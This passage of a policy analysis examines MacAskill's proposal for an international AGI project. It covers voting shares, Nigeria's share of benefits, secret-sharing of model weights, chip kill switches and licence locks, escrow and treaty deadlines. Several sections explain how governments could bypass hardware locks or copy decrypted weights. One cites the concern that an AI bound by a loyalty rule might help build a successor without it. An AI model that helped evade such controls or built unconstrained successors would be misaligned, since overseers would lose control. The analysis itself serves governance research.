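The United States would have at least two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever voting shares make up 78% of the equity or less. The project would probably start below that level, because it would sell the 23% in stages. Other governments would have to buy just over 1% of the equity to bring the United States under two-thirds if countries in good standing could vote, and just over 11% if they couldn't. Until then, the United States could amend the treaty by itself under the draft, and could even remove the clause that gives other countries their 10%.

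Negotiators could prevent this by restoring the founders' rule. They could also count non-voting shares in the total, which would keep the United States at 52%, but a major decision would then need nearly all the founders if only they could vote.

### What Nigeria would own

Suppose Nigeria, with about 240 million people, accepted the limits on training, and so did every other country outside the founding group. Half of the 10% would be split equally among the 184 countries, giving Nigeria 0.03% of the project. The other half would be shared out by population. Nigeria has about 3.2% of the people in those countries, so it would receive another 0.16%. Its total would be about 0.19%, or 0.17% if the founders also shared in the 10%.

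A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. If the project were raising $1 trillion for a training run, a 1% stake would cost about $10 billion. Nigeria's stake would be less than 0.2%, and might not count at all because Nigeria would receive it free.

If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, Nigeria would receive about $1.9 billion, or $8 per person. Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people, would receive about $270 million, or $27,000 per person. The formula therefore gives tiny countries a much stronger reason to sign than it gives large poor ones. That seems backwards, because a large country is more likely to be able to host a rival project.

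### Splitting the key to the model

Under MacAskill's plan, nobody could decrypt the project's model weights unless six of the nine founders agreed. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing to do this.

The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Two people who each know a different point on the line can work out the key together, but neither can do it alone. For a six-of-nine rule, the project would give each founder one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, a polynomial of degree five. With the right kind of arithmetic, five founders who pooled their points would still learn nothing about the key.

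This would stop a thief, or any one government, from using a stored copy of the model. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controlled the building could copy the decrypted weights then. It could also order the project's engineers, who would know how they had made the first model, to train another.

The lock also depends on how many founders agree, while the votes depend on how many shares each founder holds. Six of America's allies could therefore decrypt a model together without American consent, even though the United States could have blocked the same decision in a vote. The US government would probably notice this discrepancy before signing.

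Chips that protected a model's weights during use would make the weights harder to copy. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's existing protection did not yet cover work spread over many chips, which frontier training always requires. The paper gave its lowest rating, "speculative", to a related lock that would require several governments to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. Nobody has built a prototype of this lock or settled what should happen if one of the governments doesn't reply.

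### Switching off the chips

MacAskill's kill switches would work only if the signal arrived and the equipment responded to it. A host government could surround a data centre, cut its outside connections and bypass the switch before announcing anything. It could also copy the model to another site first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but a government could run a stolen model on far fewer chips.

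A licence built into the chip would be harder to block, because the chip would stop unless it kept receiving permission, so a host that cut the connection would disable its own chips. In one design, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal speed. Another design would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across each chip, so a saboteur would have to defeat many of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says off-switches of this kind still need research and development. It cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take four more. If work began now, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, but every member of Glenn's panel thought AGI could arrive before 2030.

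A government that held the chips could attack them in a laboratory. Specialists can edit a chip's circuits with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A back door added during design or manufacture would affect every chip, and the United States would be well placed to add one because American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building locks into AI chips and making their design public, so that the locks could serve as the trusted third party that great powers can't find among existing institutions. Every government could check the design, but it would also need to check that the factory had followed it, perhaps by cutting open a sample of finished chips.

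If each of the nine founders had a kill switch and a 2% chance every year of using it by mistake or for political advantage, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 17% a year. MacAskill also admits that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. His alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the allies destroyed their half, the project would lose about six months of growth, assuming its computing power grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has. The United States would still have the other half of the chips and, if it had copied the weights, the model.

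Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found kill switches in four of the eight sets of proposals they compared. Both work at the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They think shutting down a whole facility would still be reliable if other measures left doubt, since the operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. But they assess only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty. If the host government had seized the building, the operator would be taking that government's orders on whether to cut the power.

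### Dividing the data centres and training the AI to refuse

Putting half the data centres outside the United States needs no new technology. It would prevent the United States from seizing all the computing power, but not from seizing a working AGI. It would protect the allies best if their data centres also held a copy of the model that they could run, because they could then use their own AGI to resist a US seizure. But each extra copy would give spies another target, and other governments could also seize the chips on their territory.

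MacAskill's draft would also have the project build a rule into the AI to keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar idea of training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell works at GovAI, a British research organisation, and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They point out that developers still can't make AI refuse requests reliably, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. An AI that obeyed the rule might also help build a successor that didn't. If developers found a way to make the rule permanent, they might be unable to correct a badly written one.

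#### Whether chips should report or enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify what members do with agreements whose rules the chips enforce. A member that suddenly breaks a verification-only agreement may gain little, because the others can respond just as fast. It could gain a longer lead under chip-enforced rules if it had secretly learned to bypass them, since the others would still be trying to unlock their own chips.

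Automatic enforcement is better than reporting if even a short breach could cause a catastrophe or give someone a decisive advantage. Many advocates of a monopoly on AGI fear this, so they would seem to need automatic locks, which are further from being ready than chips that report breaches. But if chips reported a breach almost immediately, the violator might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage, which would be very difficult even with AGI.

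### Why promises of benefits may fail

Benefit sharing has to continue for years after the project succeeds. Suppose the project pays other countries $100 billion a year, and access to their chips, machinery and markets is worth $300 billion a year to the project. It then has a good reason to keep paying. If AGI later lets the project make its own chips and machinery, the other countries' cooperation might be worth only $20 billion a year, and the project would gain $80 billion a year by stopping the payments.

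Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They study a more extreme case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI to threaten their survival. The leaders' intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or because great power changes the current ones.

Reputation normally gives countries a reason to keep their word, because others can punish them later for breaking it. A country far ahead in AI might not fear that punishment, and American voters might not object if their president broke a promise to foreigners. Sacrifices made to show good faith also prove little. A government that planned to cheat would gladly make them, since it would have even more to gain than an honest one from keeping others calm until it was ready.

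But Patell and Guest think the problem could be easier in practice. Other governments would not be sure that AGI would make the United States so powerful, or that the United States would abuse that power, so partial reassurance might be enough. They might also need that reassurance only until they caught up.

### Paying before power shifts

Countries would be safer if they received their share of the benefits before anyone built AGI. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes proposals for a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people in many countries. If the fund bought shares now, it could sell some each year and invest the money where the AI companies' host government could not easily reach it.

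The 10% in MacAskill's plan is less secure, because a two-thirds vote could remove a country from good standing and end its payments. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could do this alone. The treaty could make the shares permanent property, but then a country could keep its income after breaking the rules, and members would lose one of their main ways to enforce the limits on training.

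#### Delivering in stages

Each side could also deliver a little at a time. A country might close one frontier laboratory each time it received a tenth of the agreed money or chips, so that neither side would lose much if the other stopped. This fails if one step is worth far more than the rest, as the step that produced AGI would be, so the countries giving up laboratories should receive most of what they are owed before that step.

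They could also ask for chips and capable models instead of money. A hospital in Lagos that ran a good model on Nigerian chips would not depend on next year's payment. GovAI notes that sharing such resources could help more countries develop their own AI, but could also spread dangerous abilities.

#### Leaving a deposit abroad

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would leave something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking a promise. If the deposit were due back on a fixed date, a dishonest government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping American chips indefinitely in a country that the United States does not control, while letting Americans use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The half of the data centres that would be outside the United States under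 MacAskill's proposal could serve as such a deposit.

Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. Losing a trillion dollars' worth of chips might seem a small loss to a government whose AGI could soon produce far more. The United States might also take the chips back by force, but unless it attacked the country holding them at the same time as its main target, the chips might be gone before it arrived.

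#### Holding back chips

The Netherlands and South Korea could withhold further deliveries of chipmaking machines and memory unless the payments were made. This leverage would last only while the project needed new equipment, because its existing chips would keep working.

MacAskill's plan might weaken that leverage early, because one incentive it offers Washington is a commitment from suppliers to serve it first and expand production. The suppliers would do better to promise one year's deliveries at a time. Even then, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls appear difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

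Nigeria has no chip industry to bargain with, so it would need the Netherlands or South Korea to defend its payments as well as their own. Those two countries might accept a better deal for themselves and let Nigeria's payments stop. A treaty could discourage this by suspending all chip deliveries whenever the project cut off a country that had kept the rules. But earlier agreements to share benefits have rarely reduced imbalances of power, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*. This treaty would also depend on rich countries accepting a loss for a poor one.

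### What deadlines can do

The five-year limit on MacAskill's interim terms could depend on the expert committee that decides whether AGI has arrived. Choosing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to pick its members. MacAskill's strict definition of AGI could also delay the start of the five years. An AI that still costs more than a human at some ordinary job would not meet the definition, but it might already be able to help someone take over a government. If the committee never finds that AGI has arrived, the interim terms could last until 2045.

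Finke's survey of earlier treaties shows how much can change before a deadline. The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was to run for 15 years, but the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. Its eventual successor, New START, could be extended by up to five years, and Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, a member could end the agreement after about 14 years by giving two years' notice. By the time Japan gave notice, several members had broken the treaty's spirit or terms.

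Deadlines can therefore free countries from an agreement, but they can't make a powerful country accept a fairer one. Finke assumes that members of an AI treaty might have no technical means of stopping one another, in which case a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation. Reviews are even weaker if the members who want change have no vote, as in MIRI's draft.

A better deadline would make delay hurt whoever benefits from the old terms. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by five percentage points for each year without a new agreement. It would drop from 52% to 47% after the first year, and the United States could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone. The project's chips could also stop working until six founders renewed the chip licences. The first rule would work only if the United States still respected the votes, and the second only if it couldn't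 bypass the locks.

### A body that its members could switch off

A proposal published in 2026 would put most frontier computing power in a few facilities under an international body, but let member states shut the facilities down even if the body objected. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. The new body's executive could act quickly, but a parliament could dismiss it.

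The body could punish a member that broke the rules by cutting its access to the best models, and in serious cases to computing power generally. Members would hold remote off-switches that a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use. As a last resort, a country could bomb the facilities, which the body would build far from cities to limit deaths.

A low threshold for stopping work makes it harder for a majority to abuse its power. If nine members had one vote each, any three could stop a dangerous training run, whereas under MacAskill's rules eight countries together could not order a pause. But three members could also threaten to stop useful work unless the others paid them. Only countries with powerful armed forces could use the last resort, and few would dare to bomb a facility in a country with nuclear weapons. The off-switches would depend on much the same unfinished technology as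 MacAskill's.

The body could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Governments would monitor what it did. The rule is sensible, but the monitors might struggle to tell whether an AI was looking for security flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

Under the proposal, the body might also divide computing power partly by population and need. If it used population alone, Nigeria would receive nearly 3% of what it distributed, about fifteen times Nigeria's share of the equity under MacAskill's plan. But the chips would probably be in another country, and Nigeria would need that country's permission, or the other members' help, to keep using them.
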